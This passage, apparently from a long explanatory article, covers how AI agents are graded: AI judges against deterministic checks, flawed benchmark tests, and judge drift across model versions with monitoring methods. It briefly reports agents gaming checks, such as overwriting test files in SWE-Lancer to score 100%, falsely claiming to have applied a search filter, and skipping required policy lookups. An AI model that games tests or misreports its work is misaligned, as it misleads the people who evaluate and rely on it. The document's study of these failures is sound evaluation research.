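Judges can also give too much credit. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies which of two conflicting values an agent favours, such as loyalty or fairness. No database state can show this, so the benchmark uses a judge with detailed rubrics. Three psychologists applied the same rubrics to 100 trajectories, scoring each item 0 if not met, 1 if partly met and 2 if clearly met. The judge's score exactly matched the human score on 91.8% of 1,080 items, and nearly all the other scores were one point apart. In the most common disagreement, the judge gave full credit where people gave partial credit.

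This resembles RuVerBench, where judges accepted partial evidence, though the scoring instructions may have contributed. The psychologists were told to choose the lower score when the evidence was ambiguous, so if the judge had no such rule, it would score those items higher than they did. Asking the judge again wouldn't have helped much, because it gave the same score in all five repeats on 94.8% of items.

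Over-crediting may be worse when a run ends well. In Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026), according to Im, judges caught only 45% of the defects in runs that reached a correct final answer. The cancelled booking fits this pattern, since the customer got what they asked for and the conversation ended smoothly.

### Why the results differ so much

The strength of the judge clearly matters. Im tested several judges on the same material, as did Peng and colleagues, and in both studies the strongest judge did much better than the weakest. But strength can't explain the whole gap between the studies. GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 on the coding trajectories in RuVerBench, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model from the same company, scored only about 73 on Im's customer-service runs.

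Length can't explain that gap either. The transcripts Im's judges read had a median length of 11,797 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Judges graded the coding trajectories in RuVerBench more accurately, even though those averaged 49,400 tokens.

In RuVerBench, most judges did worse on coding trajectories than on research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens. Peng and colleagues link this to length, but coding trajectories also contain failed attempts, repairs and tool output that finished reports don't.

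Their batching experiment is more informative. On a fifth of the items, they compared asking about one criterion per call with asking about several. With four or five criteria per call, every judge they tested became less accurate on coding trajectories, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes were small and mixed. Batching therefore reduces accuracy most when the judge has to search through long, scattered evidence, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

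Im tested whether missing evidence was another cause by adding the policy and by removing the limit on transcript length. Neither change meaningfully helped the GPT-4.1-mini judge. The transcript already showed the call that cancelled the booking, but the judge did not identify the cancellation as wrong.

Missing evidence did cause errors elsewhere in Im's study. One safeguard, a GPT-4.1-mini verifier, checked each proposed change to the records but received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, repeatedly objecting that the conversation didn't show the order was pending. The status was in the record, at character 950. The verifier's objections kept the customer from getting the change. Im traced a similar failure in one other run but didn't measure how common such failures were. Overall, the safeguards didn't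 significantly reduce forbidden changes.

The prompt's wording also affects how strictly a judge reads the evidence. Peng and colleagues tried a version that required each criterion to be explicitly and completely satisfied. On coding trajectories, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A strict instruction can therefore make a lenient judge more accurate but an already accurate judge less so. This may also have happened when Sol received the airline's policy.

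Some of the gap may come from the gold labels. In Im's study, annotators initially agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84.2% of runs, and on whether it had been right to change the records in only 75.0%. No judge can match labels perfectly when their annotators disagree this often. RuVerBench's annotators agreed more often, but the researchers had already removed the unclear criteria from the items.

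The most likely remaining explanation is that the judges answered different questions. Im's judges gave one verdict on a whole run, while those in RuVerBench, SkillForgeBench and Agent-ValueBench applied specific criteria. Do and colleagues' results partly support this, because two of their three judges, when asked different questions about the same runs, did worst on the broadest one. But none of these studies graded the same runs with both an overall verdict and a rubric, so this is still an inference.

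If it is right, part of the judges' success is due to whoever wrote the criteria. A criterion for the cancelled booking might be that the agent must refuse to cancel it. Even GPT-4.1-mini would probably notice the violation, since the cancellation appears in the transcript. But to write the criterion, somebody must first apply the airline's policy to that customer's booking, which is the same work that Im's one-bit rule requires.

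## How often deterministic checks are wrong

A deterministic check can give the same wrong verdict every time. In Im's study, human labellers sided with the benchmark's scoring more often than with the judge, but not always. So when a judge and a check disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

A check can reject a valid solution that its author didn't foresee, or accept an incomplete one because it tests too little. The gold answer it compares against can be wrong. A check is also software, so it can crash, run out of disk space or depend on a website that has since changed.

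### Strict rules for web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based checks and 12 AI judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. The tasks came from five benchmarks and included shopping, posting on a forum and updating IT schedules. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the runs. On a subset that two of them labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

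One task asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the rule accepts only the park's name.

The table gives each grader's precision (the share of runs it passes that really succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs it passes). Of the 12 judges, GPT-4o had the highest precision and Qwen2.5-VL had the highest recall.

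| Grader | Precision | Recall | Runs passed per 100 real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |

The last column is recall divided by precision. Out of every 100 successful runs, the rules pass 56. Those 56 are 84% of all the runs the rules pass, so the rules pass about 67 runs in total, including about 11 that failed. The rules therefore understate the agents' success by a third, while the GPT-4o judge overstates it by about a fifth.

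Neither the rules nor the GPT-4o judge ranked the agents reliably. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%. The rules gave them 25.6% and 29.5%, and the GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, so both ranked the weaker agent higher.

The rules' precision also varied by benchmark, from 25% on AssistantBench, which has only 33 tasks, to 100% on WorkArena. So a team can't assume its own check is accurate just because another benchmark's check is.

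The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and some of their mistakes were basic. One passed an agent that put cereal in the shopping cart when the user had asked it to buy the cereal. Another accepted an agent's false statement that it had applied a search filter.

A much newer judge did better on narrower questions. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, uses GPT-6.1 Sol to grade 90 of its 100 tasks because string checks are often too brittle for free-form answers. On 278 decisions about single criteria, people confirmed 94% of the judge's passes, and the judge passed 92% of the criteria that people passed. The rates for the whole benchmark may differ because the researchers sampled the judge's passes and fails separately. These rates also don't measure how well the judge would grade whole web runs.

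### Audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified grades a fix with tests that should start passing once the bug is gone and others that should keep passing. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 500 tasks in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates and flagged unfair tests. Many flaws survived this screening, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

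In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. If a correct fix uses another name, the import fails before any test can run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One description mentions only one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

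OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so 59.4% isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the reviewers found 82 flawed tasks, so if they were right, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

Unfair tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

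OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an earlier benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after this audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the researchers.

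The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, those models must be passing some of the broken ones, so a flawed task can raise a score as well as lower it.

A deterministic check can be wrong because its expected answer is wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task involving an operator that checks whether a value is absent from a list. The value 3 is absent from the list [5, 3.14159, 4], so the operator should return true, but the test expects false. The test therefore fails an agent that implements the operator correctly.

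In another audit, Datacurve, the company behind the competing benchmark DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and used an AI judge to check the tests' verdicts. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), the tests accepted incorrect solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* puts the share of wrong verdicts at roughly a third of all trials. The two accounts agree only if the 8.5% and 24% are shares of all trials, which would make the total 32.5%.

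Datacurve's audit can't show whether judges or tests are more accurate, because the company counted every disagreement between them as a test error. Datacurve also has an interest in the result.

### Code that works but isn't ready to use

A test can correctly check what it covers and still pass unacceptable work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the project developers' tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts and found none ready to merge.

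Four of the 15 had passed the tests. Three of those four did what the task required, so passing the tests usually meant the code worked. But all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, compared with 1.3 hours to do a task from scratch.

In METR's larger 2026 study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing fixes. As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, without being told which fixes came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, became 50%.

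Before this adjustment, the agents' average score was 34.9 percentage points higher on the tests than in the maintainers' reviews, and afterwards it was 24.2 points higher. Nearly a third of the original gap was therefore due to maintainers rejecting work that they or their colleagues had once approved. The maintainers' objections to the agents' code ranged from poor style to a failure to fix the bug.

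METR had maintainers review fixes for 27 bug reports that had failed the tests, and they found a valid fix for only one of the reports. This conflicts less with OpenAI's audit than it seems to, because OpenAI looked at tasks that a model often failed, and a flawed test does harm only when the agent's fix is otherwise correct. METR's sample is also small enough that the true share of reports with a wrongly rejected fix could be as high as 19%.

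### The right final state by luck

A check of the final database can't show whether an agent followed the rules. Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a flight they say they booked this morning. The agent should look up the booking date first. If it cancels without checking the date and the customer is telling the truth, the database still ends up correct.

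Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, looked for such cases in a corrected version of the airline tasks from tau2-bench. Six models, including GPT-5-chat and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted 50 tasks four times each. Whenever an agent changed a record, a program worked out which facts the airline's policy required the agent to check and searched its earlier tool calls for them. In 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed a record, it reached the correct final state but had skipped a required check. Most often, the agent hadn't checked that a new flight was available.

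The program that searched for the skipped checks was also deterministic, but its accuracy depended on which model wrote it. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand. Claude Sonnet 4's code matched every label, while GPT-5.1-Codex's code found every near miss, but about 60% of the runs it flagged were false alarms.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual changes to the records instead of whole runs. In successful runs, a standard agent skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks.

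*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that 27% to 78% of successful runs on the older tau-bench contained a hidden violation. Its definition of a violation is broader and includes telling the customer something false about a price or policy. The researchers relied on a GPT-5 judge that had the policy in its prompt, though they examined 131 cases by hand. If that judge was too strict, the true share would be lower.

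### How to validate a check

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, provide a checklist based on two requirements. Outcome validity means that the check passes a run exactly when the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity.

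Some flaws were in the software around the task. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Other checks tested too little. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, gave credit for one type of attack when a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command had never run.

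In tau-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The database should end up unchanged in these tasks, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. That agent scored higher than one built on GPT-4o.

A team can catch some of these problems by running the check on work that it already knows should pass or fail. The reference solution must pass, the untouched starting state must fail, and repeated grading must give the same result. On tau-bench's impossible tasks, however, the untouched starting state passes. One fix would be to require the agent to look up the ticket and explain its refusal.

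In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) applied all three tests to a private suite of 256 coding tasks and caught a faulty reference solution before the experiment began. But a validated check can still break later. The disk filled up during the first full round of grading, which caused 85 grader errors. Arjmandi deleted the results of 114 suspect runs and graded those runs again, which left 792 verdicts and no errors.

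The grading program had recorded these errors separately from ordinary fails, so they were easy to find. If it had counted them as fails, the agents would have looked worse, and readers could not have told why from the scores.

Scoring rules can also cause errors. Arjmandi stopped each agent after 20 minutes, but 22 of the 81 runs that reached the limit had already produced a fix that passed the tests. An early plan counted every run that reached the limit as a fail. The final study instead graded whatever code the agent had written by then.

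A check can pass all three validation tests and still be unfair. About 30 of Arjmandi's tasks have tests that use internal names from the company's code, so they can reject a valid solution that uses other names. The reference solution passes because it uses the expected names. The web shop's test would also pass all three, even though it accepts agent B's harmful repair and rejects C's sensible one.

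To catch this, the shop would need to run its tests on several different correct repairs, which should all pass, and several plausible but wrong ones, which should all fail. Zhu and colleagues also recommend measuring how much of the code the tests run and looking for odd results in trial runs. If every agent fails an easy task, for example, the task may be impossible.

### What a fair comparison needs

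A fair comparison of a judge and a deterministic check needs gold labels that come from neither. Suppose a flawless judge graded the web runs in AgentRewardBench, but a researcher treated the rules' verdicts as the correct answers. The rules pass only 55.9% of successful runs, so the judge's precision would appear to be 55.9%, making it look far too lenient. Its recall would appear to be 83.8%, because 16.2% of the runs that the rules pass are really failures, which the judge would correctly reject.

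This problem affects published results. According to Lù and colleagues, an earlier study of web agents reported 80.6% accuracy for its best judge, measured against WebArena's rules. That figure measures how often the judge agreed with the rules, not how often it was right.

The judge and the check also have to assess the same thing. If the check tests whether a bug is gone and the judge decides whether a maintainer would accept the fix, they can disagree and both be right. Each also needs the right evidence. The final state of a database can't show whether an agent looked up a booking date, and a transcript may not show whether the code runs.

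People should label the runs without seeing the verdict from the rules or the judge, and the results should list false passes and false fails separately. In AgentRewardBench, the rules' errors were mostly false fails and the judges' were mostly false passes, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

Labelling only the runs on which the judge and the check disagree saves work but misses errors they both make. For example, both may pass a near miss because the final database is correct and the conversation ends well. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 runs, a team could label all 100 and a random 100 of the remaining 900. Each shared error in that random sample would represent about nine in the full set.

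## Drift: when the judge changes between gradings

An AI judge may give different verdicts next month because the model behind it can change, whereas a test suite gives the same verdicts unless somebody edits it or something around it breaks. A team that tested its judge against gold labels in June may be using a different judge under the same name by December. Exam boards have long had a similar problem with human raters, and researchers who study AI judges have borrowed many of the boards' methods.

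### What exam boards learned about human raters

In 1890, the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote about the "element of chance" in competitive examinations, and researchers have since catalogued the ways raters err. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) defines severity as giving scores that are consistently too low compared with other raters or a benchmark, and notes that experts generally consider it the most pervasive and harmful error. Halo occurs when one overall impression influences scores that should be separate. In the web shop, a judge that rates agent A's repair highly might also give the agent's note full marks without comparing it with the code.

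A rater's severity can also change over time. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes between rater drift, in which a rater gradually departs from the agreed criteria during a session, and differences between sessions. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods. The raters drifted towards the mean, so harsh raters became milder and lenient ones stricter.

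Individual raters are hard to predict over longer periods. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that their severity and consistency were not stable from one exam to the next. The effect on students' scores can still be very small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes a study by Palermo, Bunch and Ridge of a large US testing programme from 2016 to 2018, in which changes in severity moved scores by less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. The researchers worked for Measurement Incorporated, which scores such tests. Large programmes also use many raters, whose individual changes partly cancel out.

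### Separating severity from quality

A low score may mean that the work is poor or that the rater is harsh. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two by giving each its own term:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ.

Pₖ is the chance that the work gets a score of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance that it gets k − 1. θ is the quality of the work, α is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and τₖ is the difficulty of getting from k − 1 to k. Suppose θ − δ − τₖ is 0.5. When choosing between k − 1 and k, a rater with a severity of 0 gives k 62% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 gives it 38% of the time.

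The model can separate severity from quality only if the judges' work overlaps. If one judge grades only agent A and another grades only agent B, a low average for B could mean that B did worse work or that its judge was harsher. If both judges grade some of the same runs, the difference in their scores on those runs shows how much harsher one is.

To study drift, researchers give each rater a separate α for each period. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) assumes that a rater's severity in one period is probably close to their severity in the period before, because earlier studies found that people who drift tend to do so gradually. The model also estimates how much each rater's severity tends to change between periods.

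### How an AI judge changes

A fixed model that grades each run in a separate call isn't affected by fatigue or by the runs it graded before. If a team runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the judge stays the same until the team changes the model, the prompt or the settings. But many teams use models hosted by a provider. Some model names are aliases, and the provider can point an alias at a newer version without telling users.

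Unlike human drift, a change of version is sudden. The judge may stay the same for months, and then a new one takes over every verdict on the same day. If one judge grades all the work, there are no other raters to dilute the change.

### Twelve judges and five version changes

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses in advance, then tested 12 hosted judges from four providers on 2,377 student essays. The judges graded each essay three times. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam, ENEM, which awards up to 1,000 points, and 1,400 essays in English.

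On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human graders' scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would have seen little difference between them.

The difference matters when there is a pass mark. With the mark at 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then corrected the judge's scores by its average error on 100 human-scored essays. These false fails dropped to 10%, but false passes rose to 16%, so the corrected scores still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

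Two trained raters had graded each of the English essays, so the judges can be compared with people. The two raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will tend to span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

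Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order from harshest to most lenient, but rewording the English rubric changed the order considerably.

Five pairs of judges each had an older and a newer model from the same developer. The table shows how the average score on the Portuguese essays and the agreement with the human scores changed from the older model to the newer one. The measure of agreement is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

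| Version change | Change in average score, of 1,000 | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance would produce. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students would have appeared to get 133 points worse even if their writing hadn't changed in quality.

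Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had hypothesized that version changes would be silent, shifting severity but not agreement, and this was one of two hypotheses that failed. Agreement rose when the new version's average was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away, so much of the change probably reflects severity itself. Correlation, which ignores severity, barely changed. It was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for 4.6, so a team that monitored only correlation would have missed the 133-point drop.

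The other failed hypothesis was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029 in weighted kappa, and chance alone could produce differences up to 0.107. The test could have missed smaller effects, but it gives no reason to think a team must correct for severity before comparing judges by agreement.

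When Sunkavalli compared AI judges with two human raters on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone rater. The study's planned comparison had suggested that the judges showed as much halo as trained raters or more, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo of six cheaper judges, which supports Anthropic's advice to grade each dimension separately.

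All 12 judges ran on one platform, Amazon Bedrock, so some of the shifts may come from changes in its software rather than in the models. The judges also graded essays, which contain no tool calls and are assessed on quality rather than on whether a task succeeded. The shifts may therefore be quite different in size for agent work, though judges of agent work also differ in severity, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in SkillForgeBench.

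### Three ways a new version can differ

Subtracting the average difference repairs a shift in severity, but a new judge can differ in other ways. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for a piece of work x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the work on each criterion, w is the weight it gives each criterion, b is a fixed offset, and g converts the result to the scoring scale. A new version of the judge can change w, b, or g.

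If only b changes, the origin of the scale moves, so all scores rise or fall by the same amount. The work stays in the same order, and a team can convert old scores to the new scale.

If a judge changes how much weight it gives each part of the work, the ranking can change. Suppose the old judge gives a repair's code a weight of 0.7 and its note 0.3. A repair with 9 points for its code and 2 for its note scores 6.9, as does one with 6 for its code and 9 for its note. If the new judge uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the first repair scores 4.8 and the second 7.8. A conversion table can't turn one old score into two new ones, so the team has to regrade the old work or keep the old judge.

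If g becomes nearly flat, the new judge gives almost everything the same score. The team should not use it in that case, at least not with that prompt.

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight models as judges of proposals for machine-learning research. They also had each model grade the proposals a second time, to see how much the order changed when the same model repeated the grading. The last three columns show Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two gradings put the work in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

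| Version change | Average shift, in standard deviations | Old vs new | Old vs itself | New vs itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B → Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

They class the Qwen change as mostly a moved origin, meaning a similar shift in all scores. Gemma's average shift was small because large changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so subtracting the average shift would have corrected neither.

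Mistral Small 3.2 stopped using a range of scores and gave 93% of the proposals the same one. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the defects it listed distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones even though its scores did not. Rewording the prompt partly restored the range of scores, and the same model had no such problem on a set of code reviews. A team could therefore miss this failure if it tested the new version on a different task or with a different prompt.

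According to Zhang and Yang, 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced 3.1. Much of that turnover happens without a version change. When 3.1 graded the proposals again, 38% of its own top 30% changed. In a later analysis, Zhang and Yang attribute only about 14 percentage points of turnover to the version change, and their figures imply a total of about 34% rather than 59%. The way the program breaks ties may explain the gap. If 93% of proposals have the same score, at most 7% can score higher, so tied proposals fill at least 23 of every 30 places in the top group.

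Their proposed audit uses a few dozen test items and about 200 judge calls. It first calls for withholding the new judge if more than half of the scores are identical or the judge barely separates sound work from flawed work. It then calls for regrading the work if the order changed more than it does when either version repeats its own grading, and finally for converting the scores if more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions changed.

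Zhang and Yang tried the audit on two pairs of hosted models, using only its first and last questions, and both times it recommended converting the scores. The table shows that all three open-weight pairs, including Qwen, would have failed the question about order, as would GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Taken literally, the audit would have a team withhold Mistral Small 3.2 at the first question and regrade after the other three updates. The three kinds of change are probably better treated as matters of degree that often occur together.

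### Newer doesn't reliably mean stricter or better

In these studies, newer judges were sometimes harsher and sometimes more lenient than older ones. On Zhang and Yang's test items, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash, and Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than 3.5. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next.

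Newer judges aren't always more accurate either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, on four sets of chat answers and technical questions. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved accuracy on two datasets, from 46% to 62% on one of them. After correction for the number of tests, no other increase in size and no MiniMax update reliably improved accuracy. MiniMax M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

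The MiniMax results don't necessarily conflict with Sunkavalli's, where every version change moved the scores. In three of the four datasets behind the MiniMax results, the judge picked the better of two answers. A new version that is harsher on both answers by the same amount still picks the same winner, so these comparisons can't show that it became harsher. Two versions with similar accuracy can also give different verdicts. If each is right on 85% of items, they could disagree on anywhere from none of them to 30%.

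When a score changes after someone replaces the judge, accuracy alone can't show whether the new judge is more capable or has different biases. Yang and colleagues call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity".

### A false improvement

Suppose the web shop's agent repairs 60% of bugs correctly in October. The judge passes 95% of the correct repairs and 20% of the wrong ones, so the agent's pass rate is 65%. In November, the shop rewrites the agent's instructions, which lowers its share of correct repairs to 50%. That month, the provider also replaces the judge with a more lenient version that passes 95% of correct repairs and 50% of wrong ones. The pass rate rises by 7.5 points to 72.5%, so the shop concludes that the agent has improved and keeps the new instructions, although the agent's true success rate has fallen by 10 points.

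The table shows the pass rate for each combination of runs and judge.

| | October's judge | November's judge |
|---|---|---|
| **October's runs** (60% correct) | 65% | 77% |
| **November's runs** (50% correct) | 57.5% | 72.5% |

The shop compared the top left cell with the bottom right one, which mixes the change in the agent with the change in the judge. Comparing two cells in the same column isolates the agent. If October's judge is no longer available, the shop can have November's judge grade the stored runs from October. Those runs get 77%, higher than the 72.5% for November's runs, so the agent got worse.

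This check works without gold labels if the tasks in both months are equally hard and the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate on both sets of runs. It shows the direction of the change but not its size. The new judge is worse at telling correct repairs from wrong ones, so the 10-point fall looks like 4.5 points. Only gold labels would show that the share of wrong repairs it passes has risen from 20% to 50%.

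### Pinned versions and anchor sets

The simplest precaution is version pinning, requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of an alias. The team then decides when to switch, and can first have both versions grade the same runs. But the provider can still withdraw a pinned version. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 graded the Portuguese essays but not the English ones, because the provider cut off access partway through. Zhang and Yang add that even when a hosted model is pinned, the provider may change other parts of the service. Teams also need to pin the prompt, because rewording it can change the verdicts as much as switching models can.

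An anchor set can detect changes that pinning doesn't prevent. It is a fixed set of graded items that the judge regrades from time to time. The items stay the same, so if the scores change by more than the judge's usual variation, the judge has changed. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes the same idea in a state test, where raters regraded the first year's papers so that the researchers could adjust the second year's results for changes in severity. For an agent, the anchors would be stored trajectories and any files the judge needs to inspect.

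Sunkavalli tested how many anchors a team needs when two versions grade the same essays. With 20 essays, the monitor had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. The 19-point shift between the two Opus versions required about 100. A standard approximation for an 80% chance of detection is

number of anchors ≈ (2.8 × spread / shift)².

The spread is the standard deviation of the score changes on individual items. With a spread of 47 points, the smallest Sunkavalli measured, detecting a 19-point shift takes about 48 anchors. Detecting a shift half that size takes four times as many, so a team should first decide the smallest change that would matter to it.

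The choice of anchors also affects the result. In Zhang and Yang's study, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 anchors but 0.73 stricter on the larger set of proposals. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the anchors. Half of the anchors were chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, which may explain the mismatch. Anchors drawn only from runs that are easy to grade would have a similar weakness, because a judge can become more lenient on borderline work while still grading obvious cases correctly.

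### Was it the agent or the judge?

If a team doesn't know when its judge might change, it has to check continuously. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitors the judge's scores on new work and on a fixed anchor set with human labels. A worse agent lowers only the scores on new work, but a change in the judge can affect both.

An ordinary statistical test's false-alarm rate, such as 5%, applies to a single check, so a team that repeats the test after every new score will probably get a false alarm eventually. When Li did this on data in which nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated runs.

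Li instead uses a running bet that the judge has changed. The bet starts with a wealth of 1. After each anchor, the monitor updates it:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (baseline gap − current gap)).

The gap is the difference between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The baseline is the average gap before monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets using only earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, wealth stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the team checks.

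Suppose λ is 1.6 and the judge becomes harsher, so that every gap is 0.125 below the baseline. Wealth then grows by 20% with each anchor and passes 100 after 26 anchors. Li runs ten such bets at once, one for each direction on each of five criteria, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

When scores on new work fall far enough to trigger an alarm, the monitor waits for a set number of further items. If the anchors have also triggered an alarm by then, it attributes the drop to the judge, and otherwise to the system under test.

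Li simulated streams of 1,200 chat answers in which the judge changed after the first 300. With 200 anchors and one regraded after every five answers, the monitor detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulations. With 50 anchors and one regraded after every 20 answers, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60. On a second dataset of summaries, even with the larger anchor set, the monitor detected it in only 50 of 60.

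A harsher judge is a better test of attribution because it lowers the scores on new work, which makes the system look worse. Li made the judge harsher by changing only its prompt. With the larger anchor set and a wait of 300 items, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 simulations. Too few anchors can be worse than none, because the team may trust a wrong answer. In another test with a harsher judge, the monitor used the smaller anchor set and attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 simulations, although only the judge had changed.

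In half of the 120 simulations, the agent had also become worse. The monitor was designed to report only the judge's change in such cases, because its other alarm is unreliable once the judge has changed. A team that gets this report still has to find out whether its agent changed, for example by having the new judge grade stored runs from before the alarm.

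## When agents are selected or trained on a judge's score

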